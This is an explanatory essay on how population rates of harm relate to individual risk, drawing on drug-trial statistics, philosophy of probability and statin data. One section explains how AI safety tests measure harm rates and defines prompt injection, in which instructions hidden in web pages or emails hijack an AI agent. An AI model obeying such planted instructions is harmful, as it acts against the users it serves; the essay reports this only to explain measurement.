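# Population Rates of Harm and Individual Risk in Medical Trials and AI Safety Reports

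## What a rate of harm states and what it leaves out

A rate of harm is the share of counted units in which somebody recorded a harmful event. The units may be patients in a drug trial, doses of a vaccine, messages to a chatbot or attempts to trick one. The public usually sees the rate as a percentage, such as "10% of patients had this side effect" or "2% of attacks worked". Doctors, regulators and AI developers publish these rates to describe groups, but readers often want to know their individual risk, which is the probability that one particular person suffers the harm over a stated period. The two can differ a good deal, and readers can easily confuse them when they see a percentage without the units it counts.

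Gigerenzer (2001), in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*, described a psychiatrist friend who prescribed fluoxetine (Prozac) for depression. The psychiatrist used to warn each patient of a 30 to 50% probability of developing a sexual problem, such as a loss of libido, which made patients anxious. He later said instead that three to five out of every ten patients to whom he prescribed the drug had a sexual problem, and patients took this more calmly. He then asked how they had understood the original warning. He had meant 30 to 50% of his patients, but many had thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

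That anecdote doesn't include a count of how many patients misunderstood. Eleven years later, in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, Gigerenzer and Galesic tested the same wording on 190 adults in Berlin. Among those aged 60 to 77, a third chose the "own encounters" reading, about as many as chose the psychiatrist's meaning. Among those aged 18 to 35, only 8 to 9% chose it, and most understood him correctly. A few people in every group thought that sex would be 30 to 50% less enjoyable. Gigerenzer and Galesic concluded that skill with numbers made almost no difference. In the younger group, 78% of the 74 more numerate people and 65% of the 43 less numerate people chose the intended reading, but with so few people that gap could be due to chance.

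In the encyclopedia entry *Risk Communication*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer offer two fixes. One keeps the percentage and only adds "of patients", so the percentage sign was not the problem.

### The parts of a rate

A usable rate needs an event, a unit of count, a reference class and a period of exposure. If the question is what a drug or product causes, it also needs a comparison group. A report should state the severity of the harm alongside the rate. In his original sentence, the psychiatrist described the event only loosely and left his patients to fill in the rest.

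A rate of harm depends on what the researchers count as an event, and small decisions about this can change the published figure. "A sexual problem" covered both impotence and a loss of interest, and it might have lasted an evening or a year. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS's *5 Key Things to Know About Data on Adverse Effects*, describes a trial of a drug that doctors inject into the eye. Injections can cause infection, which a doctor may classify as uveitis or as endophthalmitis, a more severe condition that can cause blindness. The researchers counted a case as endophthalmitis if the patient was prescribed antibiotics, and the rate came out just above 1%, the level at which the European regulator calls an adverse effect "common". One investigator had classified one of those cases as uveitis. If the researchers had kept that classification, the rate would have fallen below 1% and the effect would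 have been "uncommon".

The unit of count is the thing in the denominator. The psychiatrist used patients as the unit, while his patients used encounters. The reference class is the narrower group whose frequency someone reports or applies to one of its members. If a 25-year-old man with mild depression reads a figure from a study of elderly inpatients, the unit (patients) is right but the reference class is probably wrong.

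Applying a rate to anyone outside the original count is an inference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on standard care are alive after three years. The difference between those rates describes only the participants. The claim that other patients would also survive more often extends the result to a population nobody observed. Calling the treatment superior is a further step, because that judgment also depends on side effects, cost and access.

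The period of exposure matters. If the researchers in the same hypothetical trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, medical readers would have rejected the comparison. Harms accumulate over time, as deaths do, so "3% of patients" over a month is a different finding from "3% of patients" over ten years. In tests of AI systems, the closest equivalent to the period of exposure is the number of attempts a tester makes.

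A comparison group shows how often the event happens without the treatment. Medical researchers use the term adverse event for anything unwanted that happens during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. If 10% of people on a drug feel sick and 8% of the control group do too, Bastian notes, perhaps 2% had nausea attributable to the drug, and even that might be coincidence. Depression can itself dull sexual interest, so some of the psychiatrist's three to five patients in ten might have had a problem without fluoxetine, but we can't tell from his sentence how many.

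Finally, a rate leaves out severity, which is how bad the harm is when it happens. At best, researchers can define a severe event and count it separately, as the eye trial did.

### The basic measures of risk

Suppose that in a randomised trial, 10 in 100 people taking a drug develop a rash within twelve weeks, compared with 6 in 100 taking a placebo. Researchers can calculate every standard measure of harm from these two rates.

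| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk on the drug | 10 ÷ 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Absolute risk on placebo | 6 ÷ 100 | 6 in 100 |
| Relative risk | 0.10 ÷ 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Excess risk | 0.10 − 0.06 | 4 in 100 |
| Number needed to harm | 1 ÷ 0.04 | 25 |

Absolute risk is the share of a group that has the event over a stated period. Relative risk is the absolute risk in one group divided by that in the other. The drug here multiplies the risk by 1.67, which is a 67% increase. A relative risk is hard to act on without the absolute risks. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical trials, gives the example of a relative risk of 0.75 in its handbook for reviewers. This could be a fall from 80% to 60%, which might matter a great deal, or a fall from 4% to 3%.

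Excess risk is one absolute risk minus the other. Cochrane regards it as more directly relevant than a ratio, particularly when a patient has to weigh benefits against harms. Its importance still depends on the baseline risk, since an excess of 2 in 100 may be trivial when the baseline is 58 in 100 but alarming when it is 1 in 100. Cochrane also describes the excess as the estimated difference in an individual's probability of harm, though the invented trial cannot show whether that difference is the same for everybody in it.

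The number needed to harm is one divided by the excess risk. Its counterpart is the number needed to treat, which Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, defined as the estimated number of patients who must receive the new treatment instead of the standard one for one additional patient to benefit. In the invented trial, 25 people on the drug would have 2.5 rashes on average and 25 people on placebo would have 1.5, so treating 25 people adds one rash on average. One in ten people on the drug gets a rash, though a number needed to harm of 25 is easily misread as one in 25.

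The number needed to harm of 25 is also less certain than it looks. If the trial had only 100 people in each group, the usual approximation would give a 95% confidence interval for the excess (a range of values compatible with the data) from about 3.5 fewer rashes per 100 to 11.5 more. That range includes zero. Because the number needed to harm is one divided by the excess, it grows without limit as the excess approaches zero, so its interval would have to run through infinity. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* works through this problem for cancer trials. With 1,000 people in each group, the excess would lie between roughly 1.6 and 6.4 per 100, and the number needed to harm between about 16 and 61.

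Gigerenzer and Galesic quote a Mayo Clinic page that gives children on antidepressants "about a 4% chance" of developing suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. The relative risk is 2, the excess risk is 2 in 100 and the number needed to harm is 50. The clinic included a comparison group but did not say outright what the 4% was a share of. Gigerenzer and Galesic suggest that some parents might think their child would have suicidal thoughts 4% of the time, or that 4% of the pills were faulty.

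### How a test of an AI model produces a rate

AI developers measure rates of harm with a procedure somewhat like a medical trial, using prompts in place of patients. The system under test is usually a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt. Testers collect prompts, often requests for something the developer's policy forbids, and send them to the model. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and the forbidden answer on the next, and testers have to decide how many outputs to sample for each prompt. A judge, which may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or a second language model, then marks each output as harmful or not. The rate of harm is the percentage of outputs marked harmful.

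In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published such figures in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5. It sent the model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's reply did not facilitate the harm for 96.34% of prompts, so the rate of harm was 3.66%. The reference class is harmful requests, so this figure does not estimate how often an ordinary user will receive a harmful reply. It also applies only to the model without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer product. With those instructions, the rate of harm on this test was 1.46%.

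Changing the unit being counted can change the rate much more. Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that might indicate risk. Anthropic also had a second model play a user over whole conversations, and Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 69% of them, give or take 9 points. The rate is lower partly because the standard is stricter, since a harmless reply can still fall short of appropriate, and partly because a conversation gives the model many chances to fail.

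A third test in the same system card measured one event, a successful prompt injection, against two denominators. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and Anthropic's extra safeguards off, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. They occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the model. Published attack success rates mostly resemble the second number because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, they count the attacker's goals that were met rather than the attacks that worked.

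### Three questions behind one percentage

Most misreadings of a rate of harm come from treating it as a measure of something else, such as how many people are harmed, how severe the harm is, or how likely it is to happen to a particular person.

The fluoxetine figure happened to answer the first question, and simple arithmetic shows how much the patients' reading changed it. Imagine 100 patients who each have ten sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 of them would have a problem. If each of those patients has it in one encounter out of ten, 30 to 50 of the 1,000 encounters go wrong. On the patients' reading, all 100 have problems, and 300 to 500 encounters go wrong. The AI figures above do not answer the first question, because nobody in those tests was a member of the public. A success rate of 0.56% per attempt could correspond to no victims or to a great many. Anthropic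 notes that one malicious instruction on a public page can compromise any AI agent that processes it.

A rate of harm leaves out how severe each harm is. Ten rashes in 100 patients could be ten itchy wrists or ten hospital admissions. AI harm rates have the same limit when a judge only marks each reply as harmful or not. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's slightly lower score on harmful requests mainly to replies about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail, such as numerical targets for a user with disordered eating. Such a reply may do real damage to some readers, but it counts the same in the overall percentage as usable instructions for a weapon would.

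The likelihood for one person is the hardest of the three, and ordinary phrasing hides the difficulty. *Misunderstandings arising from lack of clarity about the reference category*, a University of Texas guide to statistical mistakes, attributes the fluoxetine confusion to the doctor, who spoke of the patient's own chance and so led the patient to think of his own life instead of the people taking the drug. Gigerenzer went further and argued that a probability for a single event, by definition, leaves its reference class unclear.

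In *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, the philosopher Peter Vranas (2001) agreed that there had been a miscommunication but disagreed about its cause. He argued that a statement about one patient can be clear if it means that something in this patient has a 30 to 50% chance of reacting to the drug, or that the doctor is 30 to 50% confident that a problem will occur. He worried instead about the evidence for such a statement. Every patient might have that same chance, or three to five in every ten might have a bodily mechanism that fluoxetine always triggers while the others have none, in which case each patient's chance was 0 or 1 from the start. The psychiatrist would count three to five patients in ten either way, and Vranas conceded that the count alone gives no reason to prefer the first account to the second.

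## Probability theory: what a group's rate implies for one member

A doctor has to choose which group to count before turning a count like the psychiatrist's into a probability for one patient.

### One person, many groups

Every patient belongs to many groups with different rates of harm. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, imagines a woman from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack over ten years. She may also have diabetes, smoke, or be an athlete, and each of these facts puts her in another group with its own rate. None of the rates is obviously hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn wrote about it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949.

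Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable data. But groups often overlap without either one containing the other, and almost nobody may belong to both. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell a philosophers' puzzle about a rodeo with a crowd of 1,000, of whom only 10 paid to get in. Ten of the crowd are former boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadian, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

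In this version, nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred, so he paid. The chance that he sneaked in is therefore zero, which differs from all three rates.

Medical data are seldom that specific to one person. A doctor may know the rate for smokers and the rate for diabetics without knowing the rate for people who are both. Devanesan gives the example of two drugs that researchers have studied only separately. If a patient takes both, the effects might add up, cancel out or do harm, and he concludes that no probability is rational without evidence on the interaction. That seems a little strict, since the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe them, but any probability the doctor chose would depend on a guess about the interaction.

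Statistical models have the same problem. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a model to predict, for example, whether a person will die within a year amounts to finding groups of similar people automatically. No one else is identical to the person in question, so the model's builders have to decide which differences to ignore. Equally accurate models can reflect different choices, which is one reason two risk calculators can give different estimates for the same patient.

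### What one person's probability could mean

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) noted that the figure seems to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, a genetic testing company, which stated that people with a mutation in either of two genes had risks of "up to 87%" of breast cancer by the age of 70. If so, the top of a group's range had been given as one woman's own risk. Dawid asked what would justify that step, and the answer depends on what a probability is.

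On the frequency account, a probability is the share of a long series of repeated trials in which the event happens. Its appeal is that it relies only on what can be counted. In the strictest version, developed by the mathematician Richard von Mises, the probability of a single event is undefined. A less strict version lets us apply the long-run rate to one trial if all the trials are repeated under identical conditions, as tosses of one coin roughly are. Dawid considers whether a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. There are plenty of mortality data, but to apply them to Sam in this way, we would have to believe that he was the same in every relevant respect as the people in the data.

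The propensity account treats probability as a physical tendency of the particular case. A die with 100 faces, three of them grey, has a 3% tendency to land on grey, and we can find this out by examining the die. Karl Popper proposed the idea so that single events could have probabilities of their own. It fits the way doctors talk, because when they say that a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) reduces your risk of a heart attack, they mean that the drug changes something in you rather than their opinion of you. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, interprets the phrase "the patient's risk" in evidence-based medicine as assuming this account.

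Fuller, a philosopher of medicine, doubts the assumption. Heart attacks usually happen when a fatty plaque in an artery ruptures and a clot forms, and nobody has shown that this process is a matter of chance in the way that radioactive decay is. Even if it is, the average tendency in a population may be a poor estimate for most of its members. The share of people who have a heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients. A trial is also more like an urn of coloured balls than a die we can examine, because we learn how many balls are grey without learning anything about the one in our hand. Fuller also worries that if doctors assign everyone in a population the same 3% risk, everyone becomes a patient with a risk to manage, and the drug seems to offer every one of them a benefit.

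He prefers the third account, on which a probability is a degree of belief. The best argument for using a group's rate as each member's probability is a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Suppose you are about to learn which people in a long series have a heart attack, and nothing you know lets you tell them apart. You would then give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heart attacks, whatever their order, a property statisticians call exchangeability. De Finetti proved that if your beliefs have this property, you must expect the share of heart attacks to settle at some value, and if you learned that value, you would have to adopt it as your probability for each person.

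Exchangeability requires much less than identical conditions. Dawid's example is a large class of students sitting an exam. You know that some are brighter than others, but if you don't know which, you can still treat them as exchangeable and use the overall failure rate as each student's probability of failing. Once you learn that a student named Karl is particularly bright, the rate is still accurate for the class, but you can no longer use it for Karl because it doesn't account for what you know about him.

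Fuller's reading of medical risk applies the same idea. If 3% of untreated people have a heart attack, and a doctor knows nothing else relevant about an untreated patient, the doctor should be 3% confident that the patient will have one. This figure describes the doctor's uncertainty, including uncertainty about how the patient's risk compares with other people's, so it doesn't have to match any hidden tendency in the patient. The doctor can then compare it with a second degree of belief, such as 2%, based on a trial, that the same patient would have a heart attack on a statin.

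Devanesan replied that this does not solve the reference class problem. He drew on Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), which argues that every interpretation of probability faces the problem. If degrees of belief only have to be consistent with one another, a person may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as he is 1% sure it won't. Such beliefs can't guide medicine. If evidence has to constrain them, someone must choose which group's rate to use. Devanesan also thinks that our beliefs should track propensities, and he defends Mauricio Suárez's version of the propensity account, in which a propensity depends on the specific conditions of the case. On that view, researchers should focus on causal models of how heart attacks happen and use group rates as evidence for those models.

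The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. Devanesan accepts that if a group's rate is all we know, we can do no better than apply it to a member, and Fuller accepts that his proposal leaves part of the problem unsolved. Fuller explains well what 3% means for a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing else, but he doesn't have a way to choose between 3% and the rate for smokers.

Dawid worked in the other direction, from individual forecasts to groups. Suppose a forecaster gives each person, or each day's weather, any probability she likes. We can then check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain. That check alone is too easy, because someone who always answers 50% will pass it in a place where it rains every other day. So the checks have to include any group of days that we could pick out using the information she had, such as Tuesdays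 that followed two wet days. Dawid showed that two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such check must, in the long run, agree about nearly every case.

This approach comes closer than the others to defining individual risk, but it determines the forecasts only over an endless series, so it can't fix the number for any one person. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass its test, either. The numbers also depend on what the forecaster knows. If a forecaster with little information gives everyone in a large group a 40% risk, a better-informed one will give some people higher risks and others lower ones, still averaging 40%. If outcomes are fully predictable, a forecaster with perfect information would give each person 0% or 100%. Dawid thinks that objective individual risks do not exist, but that a person can still give a well-tested probability based on stated information.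 A doctor's statement that "your risk is 3%" is incomplete without the information it is based on.

### The same average with different people at risk

The difference between a group's average risk and its members' own risks matters most when people face the same hazard many times. Suppose a drug causes a bad reaction in 1% of doses. Every person might have a 1% risk at every dose, or 1% of people might react every time while the other 99% never do. In either case, if 100 people take 100 doses each, there will be about 100 reactions, so the rate per dose is the same.

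The number of people who react is very different. Let *p* be a person's chance of a reaction at one dose, so that the chance of escaping is 1 − *p*. If the doses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't alter the chances at the next, we can multiply. The chance of escaping two doses is (1 − *p*)², and the chance of escaping *n* doses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Everyone who doesn't escape all of them has at least one reaction, so the chance of that is

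1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one reaction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is below 100% because some people react more than once and others don't react at all. In the other population, the formula applies separately to each kind of person. There *p* is 1 for the 1% who always react and 0 for the rest, so after 100 doses still only 1% of people have had a reaction.

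There are many possibilities in between, all with the same rate of 1% per dose.

| Who is at risk | Share with a reaction after 1 dose | After 10 doses | After 100 doses | Risk at the next dose for someone who reacted to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1% each time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 1% |
| Half of people, 2% each time | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 2% |
| One person in 10, 10% each time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
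| One person in 100, every time | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Researchers cannot distinguish these rows if they give each person only one dose, or if they count reactions per dose without recording who had them, however large the study is. They need to follow the same people through a second dose (see the last column). If 1 in 100 people react to the first dose and nearly all of those react again, the risk is concentrated in a few people.

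If each person's risk stays fixed and the doses are independent, then for a given average rate, the number of people with at least one reaction is highest when everyone has the same risk. Unequal risks concentrate the reactions in fewer people. Someone who applies the formula to an average rate therefore assumes, usually without meaning to, that harm is spread as widely as those conditions allow.

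Independence can fail as well. If a first reaction made people immune, everyone might react exactly once in 100 doses, and the rate per dose would still be 1%. One bad outcome can also make the next more likely. Dawid imagines Karl taking an exam repeatedly, with his confidence falling after each failure and rising after each pass. He models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Karl has an even chance of passing the first time. If his attempts were independent, he would have about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten times running, but in the urn model the chance is one in 11.

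Many students who started out exactly like Karl would end up with very different long-run failure rates. An observer would see a few who nearly always fail and a few who nearly always pass, and might look for a difference in ability that didn't exist at the start. Dawid sees the same difficulty in estimating the risk that an offender will commit another crime, since each new offence may make further ones more likely. The independence assumption is just as open to question when testers make repeated attempts against an AI model.

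### Why a trial cannot count the people a drug harmed

A comparison group lets researchers say how many extra harms a drug caused on balance. They usually can't tell how many people the drug harmed, because each person gets either the drug or the placebo, and nobody sees what would have happened if they had received the other.

In the rash trial from the previous section, 10 in 100 people had a rash on the drug and 6 in 100 on placebo. Assume that the trial was large enough to ignore chance, that randomisation made the two groups alike, and that each person has a definite outcome on the drug and a definite outcome on placebo. There are then four kinds of people. Some would get a rash either way, some only on the drug, some only on placebo, and some on neither.

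Let *a* be the percentage of people who would get a rash either way. The 10% who get a rash on the drug are these people plus those the drug harms, so the drug harms (10 − *a*)%. The 6% who get a rash on placebo are these people plus those the drug would spare, so it spares (6 − *a*)%. The trial doesn't determine *a*, but it must be between 0 and 6 because only 6% get a rash on placebo. The drug therefore harms between 4% and 10% of people and spares between 0% and 6%.

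| Rash either way | Rash only on the drug (harmed) | Rash only on placebo (spared) | No rash either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| 3% | 7% | 3% | 87% |
| 0% | 10% | 6% | 84% |

All three rows produce the same trial results. In each, the share harmed minus the share spared is 4 percentage points, which is the excess risk. Many treatments can both prevent and cause the same harm, though rashes may be an unusual example. Fuller mentions anticoagulants, which can prevent a fatal stroke in one patient and cause fatal bleeding in another, and antibiotics, which cure infections but occasionally cause a fatal allergic reaction.

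He applies the same reasoning to a Mayo Clinic decision aid for statins. It shows 100 faces, with three heart attacks over ten years among untreated people and two among treated people, and colours one face as the person the statin saved. But the trials showed only that the treated group had one fewer heart attack per 100 people, not how many people benefited. The statin might have prevented three heart attacks and caused two others.

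The number needed to harm, 25 in the rash trial, has the same weakness. It is a net figure of one additional rash per 25 people, though it sounds as if the drug harmed one person in every 25. In the first row of the table, the drug does harm one person in 25 on average and spares nobody. In the last row, it harms 2.5 people in every 25 and spares 1.5, which gives the same net figure even though one person in ten is worse off for taking it.

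Even if the first row is right, a particular group of 25 patients won't reliably contain exactly one victim. If each patient has an independent 4% chance of being someone the drug harms, the group has about a 36% chance of containing no victims, a 38% chance of containing one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more. Hutton (2010), in *Misleading Statistics*, makes this sort of complaint about the number needed to treat. It is still an average, although its supporters claimed that it replaced probabilities with numbers of patients. She recommends reporting the baseline risk and the difference in rates instead. Readers can at least use those two figures to work out the range of how many people the drug might have harmed, which they can't do with the number needed to harm alone.

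The range assumes that each person's outcome was fixed in advance. Fuller points out that a drug may only change people's chances. If so, the drug may have raised the chance of a rash from 6% to 10% for everyone in the rash trial, which would produce the same trial results. It would then make little sense to ask which rashes the drug caused.

Researchers can narrow the range with outside knowledge. If they have good biological reasons to think the drug never prevents a rash, then *a* must be 6% and the drug harmed exactly 4% of people. They can also switch the same patients between drug and placebo several times if the harm goes away and can come back. Neither method helps much with deaths.

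### Carrying a trial's effect to a different patient

A patient with sensitive skin might have a 30% chance of a rash without the drug because of her skin, compared with 6% for people in the trial. The trial's 10% rate on the drug can't be applied to her directly, because her chance is already much higher without it. To estimate her chance on the drug, her doctor has to assume that some measure of the drug's effect is the same for her as for people in the trial, and there are several measures to choose from.

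She could keep the same excess risk, 4 points, or the same relative risk, 1.67. She could also keep the same odds ratio, which compares the odds of a rash (people with one divided by people without) in the two groups, or the same survival ratio, which is the relative risk of *not* having a rash. In the trial, 90% of people on the drug and 94% on placebo had no rash, so the survival ratio is 90 ÷ 94, or 0.957. All four measures describe the trial correctly, but they give different predictions for someone whose risk without the drug differs from the placebo group's.

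| Held constant | Risk on the drug if the baseline is 1% | If 6% (as in the trial) | If 30% | If 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.7% | 10% | 50% | 117% (impossible) |
| Odds ratio | 1.7% | 10% | 43% | 80% |
| Excess risk | 5% | 10% | 34% | 74% |
| Survival ratio | 5.2% | 10% | 33% | 71% |

For the patient with sensitive skin, the drug adds 20 percentage points of risk under one assumption and 3 under another, so her own number needed to harm would be 5 or 34. No measure is the cautious choice for everyone. Compared with the other measures, the relative risk predicts the highest risk for people at high baseline risk and the lowest for people at low baseline risk.

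In 1958 Mindel Sheps proposed a rule for choosing which measure of a treatment's effect to hold constant. The rule uses the relative risk if the treatment lowers the risk of an event, and the survival ratio, which compares the proportions of people who escape the event, if the treatment raises it. Most researchers ignored her, but *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) lists fields from entomology to philosophy in which people later arrived at the same idea on their own. These independent discoveries show that the idea is a natural one, but not that drugs behave that way.

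Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, describe a mechanism that would justify the rule. Suppose some people have a biological switch that the drug turns on, causing a rash, and that the switch is equally common among people who would have had a rash anyway and people who wouldn't. To avoid a rash on the drug, a person must escape the ordinary causes, as 94% do, and also lack the switch. Since 90% of people on the drug in the trial had no rash, the share without the switch must be 90 ÷ 94, or about 95.7%, which is the survival ratio. The other 4.3% have the switch. If it is just as common among people with sensitive skin, 70% of whom escape the ordinary causes, then 70% × 95.7%, or 67%, have no rash on the drug and 33% do.

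For a treatment that prevents events, the switch blocks an event that would otherwise happen, and the same reasoning makes the ordinary relative risk constant. The argument also supplies the number missing from the previous section, because a drug that causes rashes but never prevents them must have harmed exactly 4% of the people in the trial.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the switch is unrelated to a person's baseline risk. People who already get rashes easily, such as those with allergies, may well be more likely to react to a drug. If 10% of people with sensitive skin had the switch instead of 4.3%, the patient's risk on the drug would be 37%, and the survival ratio would have underestimated it. The rule would also fail for a drug that prevents some rashes and causes others. Huitfeldt and colleagues concede that the model will rarely describe reality perfectly,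 but they defend it because it rests on an explicit mechanism, so doctors can ask how a particular drug departs from it. They argue that it is much less clear what would have to be true in the body for an odds ratio to stay constant.

That is a reasonable defence against the other measures, but it doesn't settle whether to carry over a measure of effect at all. Some researchers in causal modelling prefer to carry over the risks themselves, by finding people in the trial who resemble the patient and using their rate of rashes on the drug. This avoids choosing a measure, but those people must match the patient on everything that causes rashes. Carrying over an effect requires a match only on the things that change the effect, which should be a shorter list. A trial in people with sensitive skin would answer the question most directly. Without one, the survival ratio seems a better default than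 the relative risk when the drug causes harm through a separate mechanism. If the drug worsens whatever already causes the rash, the relative risk may be more accurate at low baselines, though it must fail somewhere before a baseline of 60%, where it predicts that everyone gets a rash.

### When a group rate is the best guide

In a 2007 paper on predicting violence, which Dawid discusses, Hart, Michie and Cooke came close to saying that group rates are useless for individuals. They imagined a player who wins whenever the dealer turns up any suit but diamonds. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% and concluded that the player can't be highly confident of winning or losing.

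Dawid rejects the calculation because the player either wins or loses a single deal, so an interval from 12% to 99% doesn't describe any possible outcome. The player can't predict the next card but does know the chance of winning, and that is enough to see that turning down an even-money bet would be foolish.

Unlike cards, patients aren't interchangeable, but a group's rate is still the best basis for a decision about one person when that person resembles the group and the decision-maker knows nothing else that distinguishes them from it. For example, someone about to take a first dose of the drug that causes reactions in 1% of doses should be 1% confident of a reaction and weigh that against the benefit. This holds for either possibility in the earlier table, whether everyone has a 1% risk or one person in 100 is certain to react.

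The kind of population she belongs to starts to matter once she has taken the dose. If she had a reaction, her risk next time could be anything from 1% to 100%, depending on the population. If she had no reaction, and only a few people ever react, she may now be safe. Her own experience, like Karl's ability, is information that the group rate leaves out, and she should use it. The same applies to a known allergy, a kidney problem or a different baseline risk.

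But using more information isn't always better. The more details a doctor considers, the fewer past patients share them, and the harder it is to check the doctor's predictions. Dawid discusses a parole board that must judge whether a prisoner called Cain will be violent. The board could consider everything about Cain, or restrict itself to a few simple characteristics with well-tested rates. He thinks the restriction is often worth it, because professionals in many fields are very confident in judgments that turn out to be far from accurate.

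Group rates are a more reliable guide for decisions about many people. A regulator considering the rash drug can expect 4 additional rashes for every 100 people who take it, if they resemble the people in the trial. That holds whether the drug caused rashes in 4% of people and prevented none, or caused them in 10% and prevented them in 6%. If all the rashes are about equally bad, the regulator needs the net figure. It would matter who was harmed if the regulator could identify those people and warn them not to take the drug, or if the harms and benefits fell on different people in a way that seemed unfair.

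Roth and Tolbert add that the reference class problem shrinks when there are many predictions to make. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. For a group of 2,000 patients, the first model predicts 30% on average and the second predicts 20%. The hospital can treat that group as a reference class and check how many were readmitted. If 21% were, the first model was wrong about the group, and the hospital can correct it. Repeating this makes the models more accurate and brings their predictions closer together. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if both models are fairly good to start with, about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 patient records would bring their predictions within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

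Two models can agree completely without identifying which patients will have a reaction. Suppose a few people always react, many never do, and nothing in the hospital's records distinguishes them. Two models that give everybody a 1% risk will then both pass the hospital's checks. The hospital can plan its beds with such a model, but a patient will need another way to find out whether she is one of the people who react.

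## Clinical data: how adverse event rates are produced

A published side-effect rate usually starts with trial participants reporting problems to researchers. Before the rate reaches a drug's label, researchers and regulators decide which reports to count, over what period, and what to compare them with. Statins show how much these decisions matter. Many people believe statins often cause muscle pain, and researchers have tested that belief in very large trials and in individual patients.

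### From adverse event to adverse reaction

Someone in a statin trial who strains a shoulder while gardening has had an adverse event, even if the statin had nothing to do with it. "Adverse reaction" is a narrower term, which the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that write drug labels, *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006), limits to events that there is "some basis to believe" the drug caused. Companies can consider whether the event was more common on the drug than on placebo, whether it was more common at higher doses, and whether it stopped when patients stopped the drug and came back when they restarted.

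On a label, though, "reaction" refers to the type of event, not to each case. Once a company decides that its drug can cause nausea, the FDA advises it to calculate the rate from all cases of nausea in the trial, including those that would have happened anyway. The agency discourages companies from leaving out cases that investigators thought were unrelated, because investigators make these judgments inconsistently. That seems sensible, but it means a label can list nausea at 10% under "adverse reactions" when the drug caused nausea in far fewer than 10% of patients. Readers need the placebo rate to see what the drug added, and US rules generally require companies to print it.

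The guidance also affects which events appear. Companies should normally round rates to whole percentages and leave out any event that was at least as common on placebo after rounding. Events that the drug didn't cause can still appear. If a drug had no effect, nearly half the events in its trial would still be slightly more common in the drug group by chance. Companies should also combine different words for the same problem, such as sedation, somnolence and drowsiness. If 4% of patients reported each of these, and no patient reported more than one, listing them separately would hide a combined rate of 12%.

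The FDA asks companies to warn readers, above the trial results, that they can't directly compare the adverse event rates with those from another drug's trials, and that the rates "may not reflect the rates observed in practice".

### Muscle pain in the statin trials

Reith, Baigent and colleagues in the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled the individual records of 123,940 people from 19 trials that compared a statin with placebo (*Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, 2022). The trials were double-blind, so neither the participants nor the staff knew who was taking the statin. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1% of people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% on placebo.

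A leaflet could truthfully say that 27% of people on statins had muscle symptoms. But the rate on placebo also rounds to 27%, so under the FDA's guidance a company with these results would normally leave muscle symptoms out of the label's table. The guidance makes an exception when other evidence suggests that the drug was responsible, as the timing of the symptoms does here.

In the first year, people on statins were 7% more likely to report muscle symptoms for the first time. That was 11 extra reports per 1,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 16. A person-year is one person followed for one year, so 500 people followed for two years make 1,000 person-years. After the first year, there was no significant excess.

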